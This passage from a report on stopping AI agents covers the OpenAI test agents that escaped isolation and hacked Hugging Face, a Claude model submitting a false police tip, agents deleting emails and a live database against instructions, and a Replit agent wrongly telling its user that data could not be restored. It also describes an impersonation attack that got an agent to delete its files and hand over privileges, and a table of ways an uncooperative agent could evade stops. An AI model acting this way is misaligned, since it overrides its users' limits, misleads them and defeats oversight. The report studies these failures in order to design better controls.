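Even an attentive user needs a way to stop the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way for users to pause or stop them. Four others, Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, had no documented way, although they could act without supervision. The published summary gives no result for the remaining six.

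Some platforms for business agents only let users stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. An employee who did either to stop the $40,000 payment would also halt every legitimate payment and all other agents' work. People are likely to hesitate before causing that much disruption. Users of two web-browsing agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, could not intervene while a task was running.

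A user also has to know that something is wrong. Only ten of the 30 agents gave users a detailed record of the agent's actions along with the model's visible reasoning. For many business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether anyone could monitor an individual run.

The index relies on public documents and correspondence with developers, not on tests, and only four developers gave substantive comments. It may therefore omit controls that developers haven't documented. Documented controls may also not work, as Khan's tests of agent frameworks showed.

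### OpenAI's test agents at Hugging Face

The next four cases show more of what happens between the first sign of trouble and the end of an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to find and exploit security flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Agents left the test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An outside investigation by METR (2026) and Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had been communicating with one another. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

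The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI staff traced the activity to a test run | Nothing: on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| July 5 | An outage and a new alert led staff to an intrusion in an internal software service | They took the service offline and revoked agents' credentials, but security tests resumed on July 7 |
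| By July 16 | Hugging Face detected an intruder in its own systems | It ended the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| July 19–20 | Another alert led OpenAI to evidence that linked its agents to Hugging Face | It halted the tests and cut network access |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI found a further version of the model still running | It shut this version down on July 29, six days after staff had reported every related workload stopped |

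OpenAI halted the tests 23 days after the June alert. On June 27, its staff had a warning, knew which test had caused it and could have ended the run. In Perez's terms, a stop was available but unused. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. It also says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognise at the time how significant the agents' communications were.

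Stopping that one run in June might not have prevented the attack, and OpenAI's later decision to resume testing was at least as important as its decision not to stop the run. The company stopped and repaired part of the system on July 5 and restarted the tests two days later, and the agents reached the internet on July 8. An earlier halt would have helped only if the company had kept the tests off until it understood how the agents were working together.

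Hugging Face knew about the attack and could protect its own systems, for example by replacing stolen credentials, but it could not switch off OpenAI's agents. OpenAI could, but it did not connect them to the attack until four days after Hugging Face announced it. The two companies made the connection only by comparing their findings. An invoice company and its bank could face the same problem, since the bank might notice a suspicious account before the company did.

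On July 20, after the halt, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI also had to rebuild parts of its infrastructure, and it could not undo the download of four private code repositories from Hugging Face.

OpenAI later ran its automatic review system on recordings of the incident. The company uses this system in its products but had left it out of the tests. The system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, which is encouraging evidence about detection. But OpenAI already had an alert on June 27, and the outside investigation largely did not examine how the company handled it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to cover only July 7 to 13.

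### Forms that Anthropic's model submitted on real websites

The intrusion lasted for days, so people had time to stop it, but a web form takes effect as soon as someone submits it. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages as part of a test. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip form indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later.

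The police then found the tip in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective spent time on it. The recipient's filter stopped the tip, rather than any safeguard Anthropic had put around the agent. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". A better-written false tip might have passed the filter, and investigators could have acted on it for weeks before anyone told them where it came from.

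Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. These instructions did not rule out submitting forms, and because no gate enforced them, they worked only if the model followed them. A gate that allowed submissions only to approved websites would have blocked the tip without any need to judge whether it was destructive. Some useful tests would have failed, but the company could have added sites to the list as it checked them.

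The false tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Others involved a sensitive form on a different website and data that a model accessed by working around a restriction. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping. It says the cases had minimal real-world impact, and it notified every government agency involved.

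Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. This is a broad stop, but it is easy to enforce and does not depend on recognising each kind of misconduct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a narrower safeguard, a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is the right point to intervene, but the classifier might not have caught the police tip, because that test was supposed to have internet access.

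### Users who struggled to stop a deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, watched an AI agent delete her emails and could not stop it from her phone, according to her posts on X. She had asked it to suggest emails to delete or archive and to wait for her approval. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through a chat app.

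Yue's instruction to wait for approval had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent program had to compress the earlier conversation to fit the model's limits. By Yue's account, the compression removed that instruction. The agent began deleting emails and kept going after she sent several messages telling it to stop, until she ran to the computer and ended the program.

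Yue noticed the problem at once, owned the agent and had every right to stop it, but from her phone she could only send the model more text. The control that worked was on the computer, outside the conversation. The approval rule also existed only in the conversation, as a sentence that the program could drop without warning. If the program had required a click before each deletion, losing that sentence would not have mattered. Ending the program did not restore the emails it had already deleted.

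A coding agent made by the company Replit caused a similar loss in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had declared a freeze on changes to an application he was building, but the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin learned of the deletion only afterwards, so he had no chance to stop it. He complained publicly that the product gave him no way to enforce a freeze.

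The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, the data might have been lost permanently. A person recovering from an agent's mistake should therefore check the backups directly rather than rely on what the agent says is possible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. That change removes the agent's access to the live data, so it works even if nobody is watching and the model ignores an instruction.

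Both accounts come mainly from the users' own public posts. They are good evidence that the failures happened, but not of how common such failures are.

### An agent that obeyed a stranger's shutdown request

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, also reports on OpenClaw agents. Twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that could use email, a chat service and a command line. In one test, which is the case cited earlier from Perez, a researcher posed as an agent's owner by using the owner's display name. In a channel that the owner and the agent had already used, the agent detected the deception because the account's ID number had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent accepted the false name, shut itself down, deleted its files and gave the researcher its administrative privileges.

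In this case, the stop itself was the harm. No overseer intervened, even though the agent had already refused the same person in another channel. That refusal did not carry over to the new conversation, so the attacker only had to try again there.

The real owner still controlled the machine but could not have recovered the agent just by restarting it. The deleted files included the agent's stored memory and settings, and the impostor had gained administrative access. The owner would first have had to restore the files from a copy the agent could not reach and revoke the impostor's access.

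Checking the sender's identity outside the model would have prevented this deception. Limiting what a stop command can do would add a second protection. An ordinary shutdown does not require deleting memory or transferring privileges, so the agent program could refuse both even when the sender seems genuine. An impostor could then interrupt the agent but not take control of it.

The test was designed to find weaknesses, and the researchers chose which attacks to pursue. It shows that the failure can happen in a working system, but not how often strangers succeed.

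### What reported incidents cannot show

Prevented harms rarely reach a public record. If a gate rejects a fraudulent invoice before anyone loses money, the company has little reason to report it. The AI Incident Database accepts near harms but does not label them consistently, so Perez could not determine how many it contains.

This can distort how successful oversight appears. Suppose that criminals attempt 1,000 fraudulent payments. Gates block 900, and staff halt 20 of the other 100 while they are under way. If only those 100 are recorded, the recorded stop rate is 20%, although the companies stopped 92% of all the attempts. If better gates then block 950 and staff halt 10 of the remaining 50, the recorded rate is still 20%, although the true rate has risen to 96%. Perez's finding that nothing stopped 80% of the recorded systems therefore doesn't give a failure rate for AI oversight.

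Records also miss harms that nobody noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work for unauthorised access to outside systems, which found three incidents. In August, staff gathering material for METR discovered transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. For about seven months, even Anthropic's own count of such incidents would have been too low.

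Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This makes it less likely that another serious case exists, but the scan could have skipped one or Claude could have misjudged it. Most companies that use agents probably search their records far less thoroughly.

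Even a complete list of harms would not give a failure rate, because it would omit the number of actions that went well. Ten wrong payments would be alarming among 100 but much less so among ten million. A yearly increase in reports could mean that agents had become less safe, that more people were using them, or that journalists had become more interested.

Incident reports often omit details about the state of the oversight too, such as whether a monitor was offline, how many requests an approver had handled that day or when the first alert arrived. Companies also decide what to disclose about their own failures. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved in its October cases, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gave less detail as a result. These are good reasons, but outsiders then cannot check how long each action lasted or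 who could stop it.

A company can fill some of these gaps with a private log. For every payment its gates hold, the invoice company could record which overseers were working, who made the decision, how long it took and whether the payment later proved fraudulent. It could also investigate a random sample of completed payments, because records of held payments would not include frauds the gates let through. If it checked 500 of 100,000 completed payments and found two frauds, it would estimate about 400 undetected frauds in total, although with so few cases the true number could plausibly be from about 50 to 1,400.

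## Accident investigations from drilling, aviation, trading and automated driving

Reports of AI incidents often leave out the details of how oversight failed. Accident investigators and financial regulators usually establish those details, so older industries can show more fully how a stop fails. The five cases here attracted attention because they went badly, so they don't show how often stops fail.

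### Deepwater Horizon: divided command and a faulty automatic shutdown

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas surged up a BP well about 40 miles off Louisiana and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven people died, and the well leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The last physical barrier was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed. One of them, the blind shear ram, had blades to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. The crew could trigger it with an emergency disconnect button, which would also release the rig from the well. If an accident cut the rig's links to the seabed, a "deadman" system was supposed to close the ram automatically.

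The times below come from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8:51 p.m. | Oil and gas start to enter the well, which the crew believes is sealed |
| 9:31 p.m. | The driller investigates an odd pressure reading |
| About 9:43 p.m. | The crew closes one valve of the blowout preventer, but it leaks |
| About 9:47 p.m. | The crew closes another valve, which stops the flow, but gas above it keeps rising |
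| About 9:49 p.m. | The first explosions occur |
| 9:52–9:56 p.m. | A crew member presses the emergency disconnect button, and the rig stays attached |

Two people could claim command of the rig. The installation manager was in charge while it was connected to a well, and the captain was in charge when it was travelling or in an emergency. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) traces this arrangement to a clerical error by the Marshall Islands, where the owner had registered the rig.

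After the explosions, the supervisor responsible for the subsea equipment told the captain that he was going to disconnect. The captain replied, "No, calm down. We're not EDSing", referring to the emergency disconnect system. The supervisor went to the panel and pressed the button anyway. The panel showed what looked like a normal sequence, but the signal never left it because there was no hydraulic power. About five minutes later, the installation manager arrived, and the captain asked for permission to disconnect. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, the captain did not know he had the authority to do so himself. At a hearing, the manager who supervised the rig from land was asked about the importance of knowing who is in charge in an emergency. He answered, "It never occurred to me to ask", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (2010).

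The confusion probably did not change the outcome, because the button no longer worked when the supervisor pressed it. Disconnecting had a better chance of working in the 18 minutes between the odd pressure reading and the first explosions, but the crew had not been trained to recognise when to do it. The engines could ignite the gas, but the bridge crew had not learned when gas alarms meant that they should shut the engines down. The alarms did not do this automatically, and nobody did it by hand. The crew had also silenced some gas detectors so that false alarms would not wake people, and had bypassed a separate automatic power cut-off, reportedly for five years. Needless stops are dangerous because they create the same pressure to bypass a safeguard.

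The deadman system had two control units, the blue and yellow pods, either of which should have been able to close the ram. Both had wiring faults. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board believes the blue pod wrongly registered a loss of power from the rig and ran on its own battery until the battery was flat. In the yellow pod, a critical valve had two electric coils, either of which could open it, but the faulty wiring made them work against each other. But a weak battery probably disabled one coil, which left the other free to open the valve.

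On this account, the ram closed, but the pipe had buckled and moved off-centre. The blades punctured the pipe without sealing the well and restarted the flow that the crew had stopped minutes earlier. Other investigators disagree about whether the deadman system worked that night. The ram may instead have closed two days later, when responders used underwater robots to trigger a different system. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Executive Summary* (2016) still calls it likely that the deadman system activated that night. The wiring faults are more certain, because technicians found them in the recovered equipment.

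The rig's operators tested the blowout preventer's everyday functions every week, but neither US rules nor industry guidance required them to test the deadman system. Even a test might have misled them, because the failing battery masked the wiring fault. In three trials after the accident, the yellow pod completed the shutdown sequence every time, though late in the first.

The U.S. Coast Guard recommended regulations that clearly designate one person in charge, both in normal operation and in an emergency. By 2012, the Code of Federal Regulations required rigs that hold their position with thrusters, as Deepwater Horizon did, to have a deadman system and guards against accidental disconnection. A later rule, *§ 250.734*, gave operators until April 2021 to install a dedicated store of hydraulic pressure on the seabed for such systems. Regulators amended that section again in August 2026,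 so these terms may have changed. In 2014, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board warned that the tests introduced after the accident could still miss the faults it had found.

A company with two independent ways to stop an agent should therefore test each one with the other switched off. If both are on, the agent may stop even though only one of them works. This testing is much easier with software, because staff can start a copy of the agent with fake payments and cut its connection on any working day. The stop also needs power, network and credentials separate from the agent's, because the fault that makes a stop necessary may disable anything they share.

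The restarted flow shows the danger of automatic stops that operate regardless of what people have already done. For example, a dead man's switch that revokes the bank key could block an employee's attempt to cancel a payment.

Waiting for permission is harder to justify in software, because an operator can usually reverse a hold on payments within minutes, while cutting a drill pipe is drastic. An agent that takes 20 actions a minute could also take about 360 in the 18 minutes that the rig's crew had, which strengthens the case for letting any employee impose a short hold.

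### Überlingen: opposite orders with 44 seconds left

On July 1, 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev Tu-154M passenger jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. An air traffic controller at the Swiss company Skyguide was also responsible for keeping them apart.

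The controller's equipment was degraded. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), which appears to rely on early findings, reports that the main telephone line was out of order and that the controller was trying to reach another airport on a reserve line until two minutes before the crash. The ground system that warns of approaching conflicts was also out of service. According to the Aviation Safety Network's summary of the official findings, a second controller had gone to rest, a practice Skyguide had tolerated for years during quiet nights.

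The final minute went as follows:

- 44 seconds before impact, the controller gave the first instruction to avoid a collision, telling the Tupolev to descend.
- TCAS then told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. One member of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that the system said "climb", and another answered that the controller was guiding them down.
- Both aircraft descended, and the Boeing's crew reported by radio that they were following TCAS.
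- Eight seconds before impact, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster.

Either order would have separated the aircraft if the other crew had done the opposite. The aircraft were in danger because one crew obeyed the controller while the other obeyed TCAS. In a finding quoted by FlightGlobal, Germany's air accident investigator, the BFU, found that the only allowed response to a TCAS instruction was to follow it, even if that meant departing from a controller's orders. Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* reports that the final report blamed both the controller and the Tupolev's pilots. But the pilots were not solely to blame, because the published rules were incomplete and partly contradictory and left them to decide in the air whether to obey the controller or TCAS.

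The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets worldwide standards, later stated explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller orders the opposite. Even so, Swiss investigators reported in 2013 on another near-collision in which a crew began to follow TCAS and then switched to the controller's instructions. The aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

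A company that runs agents needs a similar rule, but it should not copy aviation's. TCAS has priority because it does one narrow task with its own measurements and has to act within seconds. There is no comparable reason to let a language-model monitor overrule a person when it reads the same forged email as the agent. A payment, unlike an aircraft in flight, can also be paused. If the monitor orders a stop and the employee orders a release, the program should hold the payment until someone resolves the disagreement.

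Holding still does not resolve conflicts between two agents whose actions must fit together. Suppose two agents have each paid the same invoice, and the program instructs the first to cancel its payment and the second to keep its own. An employee who sees only the second payment orders that one cancelled. If both agents obey, the supplier gets nothing. If the employee had instead ordered the first agent to keep its payment, the supplier would have been paid twice. The program should issue both instructions together and send any human correction to the same place.

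Air traffic control also had a useful rule for degraded equipment. When the ground warning system is out of service, the required horizontal distance between aircraft rises from five to seven nautical miles, according to AIN. On that basis, the controller at Überlingen should have acted at least 90 seconds before the crash, but the rule depended on an overloaded person to apply it. A payment system could likewise lower its limits when a monitor goes offline. The agent program can and should do this automatically, because an agent taking 20 actions a minute could take about 15 in 44 seconds, the time that remained after the controller's first instruction.

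### Citigroup: 711 alerts and no limit on the whole order

On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but created one worth $444 billion by entering the order incorrectly. The day was a UK bank holiday, according to Stephenson Harwood's *All fingers and thumbs*, but the error reached markets elsewhere in Europe.

Citigroup's controls were switched on, and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that some of them blocked $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. By the time the trader tried to cancel the order, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares.

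Citigroup's controls included "hard" blocks, which a trader could not override, and "soft" blocks, which a trader could. Alerts from both appeared in a single pop-up. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* records that the order generated 711 alerts, of which 65 were hard blocks. The trader, who had the power to stop the order, could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling, at most about 2.5% of the alerts, and could override every soft block without reading the rest.

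Most seriously, Citigroup had no hard block on the order as a whole. The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in 'fat-finger' error* quotes the FCA's finding that such a block would have rejected the entire basket before any of it reached the market. Citigroup's real-time monitoring was also too slow to escalate internal alerts. The two regulators fined the firm about £61.7 million in total.

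This is the closest of the five cases to the invoice agent, because a person approved a software action that was hard to reverse. The remedy is also similar: a gate should check the total as well as each line, show the few decisive warnings first, and refuse outright any order far outside the normal range. A desk that intends to sell $58 million would lose little from a hard limit of $1 billion. That limit would have stopped this order, which was more than 400 times larger.

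An agent makes soft blocks more dangerous. If the payment tool returns a warning to the model and accepts a second request marked "proceed anyway", the model is in the trader's position, and it can answer 711 warnings in one output. The program should accept an override only from someone other than the agent, and that person needs to see the reason for it. The gate also needs a limit that all copies of an agent share. If a company starts 100 copies with the same mistaken setting and a limit of $10,000 each, they could send $1 million without any copy exceeding its limit.

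The algorithm released the order slowly, which probably prevented a far larger loss. It had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion when the trader's cancellation took effect. A payment program could likewise send an unusually large batch in small portions, although a portion already sold or paid may be impossible to recover. The trader wanted to undo the mistake, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may see no reason to cancel, so someone else must watch the first portions.

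### Cruise: a manoeuvre that added to the injury

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also struck her. The taxi's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. According to Cruise, the taxi then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

A minimal risk condition is the state a self-driving car should reach after a fault. Pulling out of traffic is often a sensible way to reach it, since a stopped car can cause another crash. In this case, the safest action was for the car to stay where it was. Its sensors and brakes could still stop it, but the software chose the action using a wrong description of what had happened. No separate check confirmed that the space under and around the car was clear before it moved again.

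Both Cruise and its regulators had the authority to stop the whole fleet. California suspended the company's driverless licence on October 24, 22 days after the crash, according to Luu's summary of an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Michigan Public (2024) reports that Cruise had not adequately informed regulators of the car's full role. Cruise also paused its driverless service in every market, and its chief executive resigned. Regulators need evidence to decide whether to stop a fleet, and in this case much of it came from Cruise itself.

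The equivalent risk for a software agent is that it misdiagnoses a failure and starts the wrong recovery procedure, such as resending a payment that the bank has already accepted. Staying still is usually safer for a payment program than for a car in traffic, and a duplicate payment, unlike an injury, may be reversible. But a program can make this mistake far more often, because every copy that loses its connection may send its payment twice.

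### Waymo: a safe pause that overloaded the people who could end it

Two years after the Cruise car moved when it should have stayed put, Waymo's driverless taxis had the opposite failure, also in San Francisco. ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025) reports that a power cut on December 20, 2025, began at about 1:09 p.m. and affected some 130,000 customers. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

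Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a power outage, but that the outage also caused a surge in confirmation requests. This created a backlog that delayed some answers and added to congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the outage disrupted mobile networks, so lost connections may have contributed, although Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog.

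Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It then began an update that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. That demand is reasonable because an earthquake could block roads and cut communications while also increasing the number of requests.

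The design was fail-closed, and each car's decision to ask for help may have been reasonable, but many cars asking at once caused trouble. A company might overlook this risk when it decides how many reviewers its agents need. Suppose 1,000 agents each ask for help about once every 100 minutes, and the reviewers can answer 40 requests a minute. Normally, ten requests a minute arrive, a quarter of what the reviewers can handle. If a supplier database fails and every agent asks for help within ten minutes, 100 requests a minute arrive. At the end of the ten minutes, 600 requests are still waiting, and the last will take another 15 minutes to reach a reviewer.

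It is better to group requests that have the same cause, so that one person can answer the shared question for all of them, than to hire enough reviewers for the worst day, which would be expensive. Stanford CIS observes that some stalled robotaxis blocked others, and that clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car separately. Agents can also block one another when a paused agent keeps a shared file locked. The program that pauses an agent should release such locks, unless the file is half-written.

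Giving a single answer for a whole group also increases the damage if that answer is wrong. Reviewers could use one answer to keep holding 600 payments during an outage, but should not use one to release them all. Unlike a stopped car, a held payment does not block a street, so the company can often leave it waiting while reviewers handle urgent requests first. But software can add to the queue much faster than a taxi company can add cars, so the program should limit how many new agents can start while reviewers have a backlog.

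### When the system works against its own stop

The equipment in these cases failed, and people misunderstood it, but none of it tried to avoid being stopped. Perez describes four categories of stop: simple stops, such as an escalator's; the ordered shutdown of a process plant; the coordinated stops of a railway network; and stops for AI agents. Perez puts agents in their own category because control is divided among several organisations, activity may continue elsewhere after a stop, and a capable system may find a way around the stop.

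Some of the remedies above would therefore be too weak for an agent that resists. For each case, the table gives a way such an agent could exploit the weakness and a design that would make this harder. These are deductions from the cases, and none of the investigations tested them.

| Case | What an uncooperative agent could do | A stronger design |
|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon | Send false "all is well" signals so that the automatic stop never starts | Only an overseer can produce the signal, with a key the agent cannot read |
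| Überlingen | Choose whichever of two conflicting orders lets it continue | The program applies the priority rule before the model receives either order |
| Citigroup | Split one large payment among many copies or accounts | One limit covers every copy, recipient and credential |
| Cruise | Describe its situation in a way that permits the next action | The program gets the facts from the bank or another outside source |
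| Waymo | Fill the review queue with harmless requests to hide or delay a harmful one | Each agent has a limit on requests, and an unanswered request never becomes permission |

Each of these designs also helps against ordinary mistakes, so a company can adopt them without first deciding how likely resistance is. The shared limit is probably the best value for the invoice company. It would catch a mistyped amount, a faulty setting copied to 100 agents or a deliberate attempt to split a payment, without anyone having to judge which had occurred. It would not catch a single fraudulent payment below the limit, so the company still needs someone to check the account.

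## Who has the authority to order a stop under laws, company policies and escalation rules

Whoever checks the account number also needs the power to hold the payment. Perez argues that "kill switch" is a misleading term because it suggests that stopping an AI system is only an engineering problem. A working stop has to settle four questions, which look like this for the invoice agent:

- What can be stopped? The company can hold a payment until its program sends it, but after the bank accepts the order it needs the bank's help.
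- Who may stop it? A clerk who notices the new account number may have no right to hold the payment.
- On what evidence? The company must decide whether an unexplained change of account is enough, or whether somebody has to show that the email was forged.
- Whose knowledge counts? If the real supplier phones to say that its bank details have not changed, the employee who answers should treat this as a reason to hold the payment, even though the caller is an outsider.

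The person who recognises the danger is often not the one with the authority to order a stop, and the person with that authority may lack the technical means to carry it out.

### A stop made under export-control law

In June 2026, the US government forced the withdrawal of two AI models, although no US law specifically empowered it to stop an AI system. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, with classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It gave only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers access to Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted.

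On June 12, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

Anthropic had the technical means to stop, but the other three questions were in dispute. The government cited a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards and disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent process set by statute. Access returned in stages and was global again on July 1, after Anthropic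 trained a classifier that blocked the bypass.

The order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no way to block only those users, so all users lost access. A company whose invoice agent ran on Fable 5 could have lost the agent for 19 days even if nobody had questioned the company's own payments. At 1,000 payments a month, about 600 would have been affected. Such a company therefore needs a plan for stops that somebody else orders, such as a second model or staff who can pay routine invoices by hand.

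### Seven binding requirements among forty instruments

Perez surveyed forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company frameworks whose main purpose is to govern AI. Seven of them contain a binding requirement to stop something or to make stopping possible.

| Instrument | Who may or must act | Trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | The system's provider, the organisation using it or its assigned overseer; authorities can restrict, withdraw or recall it | Mostly a risk or a breach of the Act | The system, its use or its sale |
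| California AI Transparency Act (2024) | The provider, within 96 hours | A licensee has removed the system's ability to label its output | That licensee's use |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | The provider, then regulators | Illegal content, then a serious case or a refusal to correct it | The content, then the service |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | The provider, then regulators | A major security threat, or a serious or uncorrected violation | The service |
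| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The system |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI (2026) | The science and technology minister | A violation found by an investigation | The violation, which can mean providing the system |
| Vietnam, Law on AI (2025) | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident | The system |

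The forty instruments include thirteen US state statutes on companion chatbots, none of which contains a stop requirement. If these statutes were counted as one instrument, seven of 28 would contain such a requirement. The California law would do little to stop a harmful action, because it concerns missing labels.

Only the EU law, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean law provide for stopping an AI system in operation. No instrument in force covers the servers, the processors or the power supply, which are among the six places where someone can halt an agent. None specifies the order of shutdown steps. Only China's 2026 measures require a provider that stops a service to keep the relevant records.

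The survey leaves out rules for older activities in which companies now use AI, such as driving, so its count of seven may not include all of a company's duties to stop a system.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that human overseers can halt them in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Under Article 26(5), the organisation using the system (the deployer) must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed.

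Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, to the high-risk uses it lists, and a year later to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to December 2027 at the latest and the second to August 2028 at the latest. A company should check the amended text before relying on the original dates. The listed uses include assessing a person's creditworthiness, but they don't include paying suppliers, so neither article would normally cover the invoice agent.

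A bank that suspects its credit-scoring system is wrongly rejecting applicants must suspend its own use of the system, but other banks can keep using it. The Act does not specify which employee decides, what a safe state is or who may restart the system. No public authority can order anyone to press the stop button, but a national authority can have the system recalled, which may include disabling it.

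Perez also criticises the trigger, because the deployer has few independent ways to discover a risk. The provider writes the instructions, and the deployer usually cannot inspect the model. Later duties are mainly to notify, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. Providers have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for the most widespread cases. In those two days, an agent that takes 20 actions a minute could take 57,600.

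*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, argues that companies should have to show oversight of each consequential action, not just of the model. An agent allowed to read, export and delete data can steal it by combining those three permitted actions. The post recommends an open-source tool for keeping records of this oversight. In a reply, Remy Wehrung objects that the first question is why the company granted those three permissions together, and warns that checking everything could destroy the agent's usefulness.

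These positions are compatible, because an investigator would want to know both who released this payment and why the invoice agent could pay new accounts at all. The Act does not prescribe a particular technical design, so logging every action is one way to show oversight but is not an established legal requirement.

### Emergency shutdown in Korea and Vietnam

Korea's older law comes closest to letting a public official order an emergency stop. The head of any central government agency can ask a developer, user or provider to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But because any agency head can make the request, each may assume that another will. Also, the science and technology minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency could request a shutdown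 that a company has no way to carry out.

Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, does not close this gap. It lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. It also funds research into how the older law's emergency shutdown might work.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help to resolve it. State agencies can require a suspension if necessary. Systems that were already running have a transition period (18 months in finance), during which the responsible authority can also request a suspension when it determines that a system poses a risk of serious harm. Perez says the law assigns responsibility for stopping a system more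 completely than any of the other national instruments.

Neither country's law would help much with the $40,000 payment. A financial loss is not harm to life or body, and a single fraud may not count as a serious incident. Even if it did, an agency could not act before the bank accepted the order.

### Who could order a stop under US proposals

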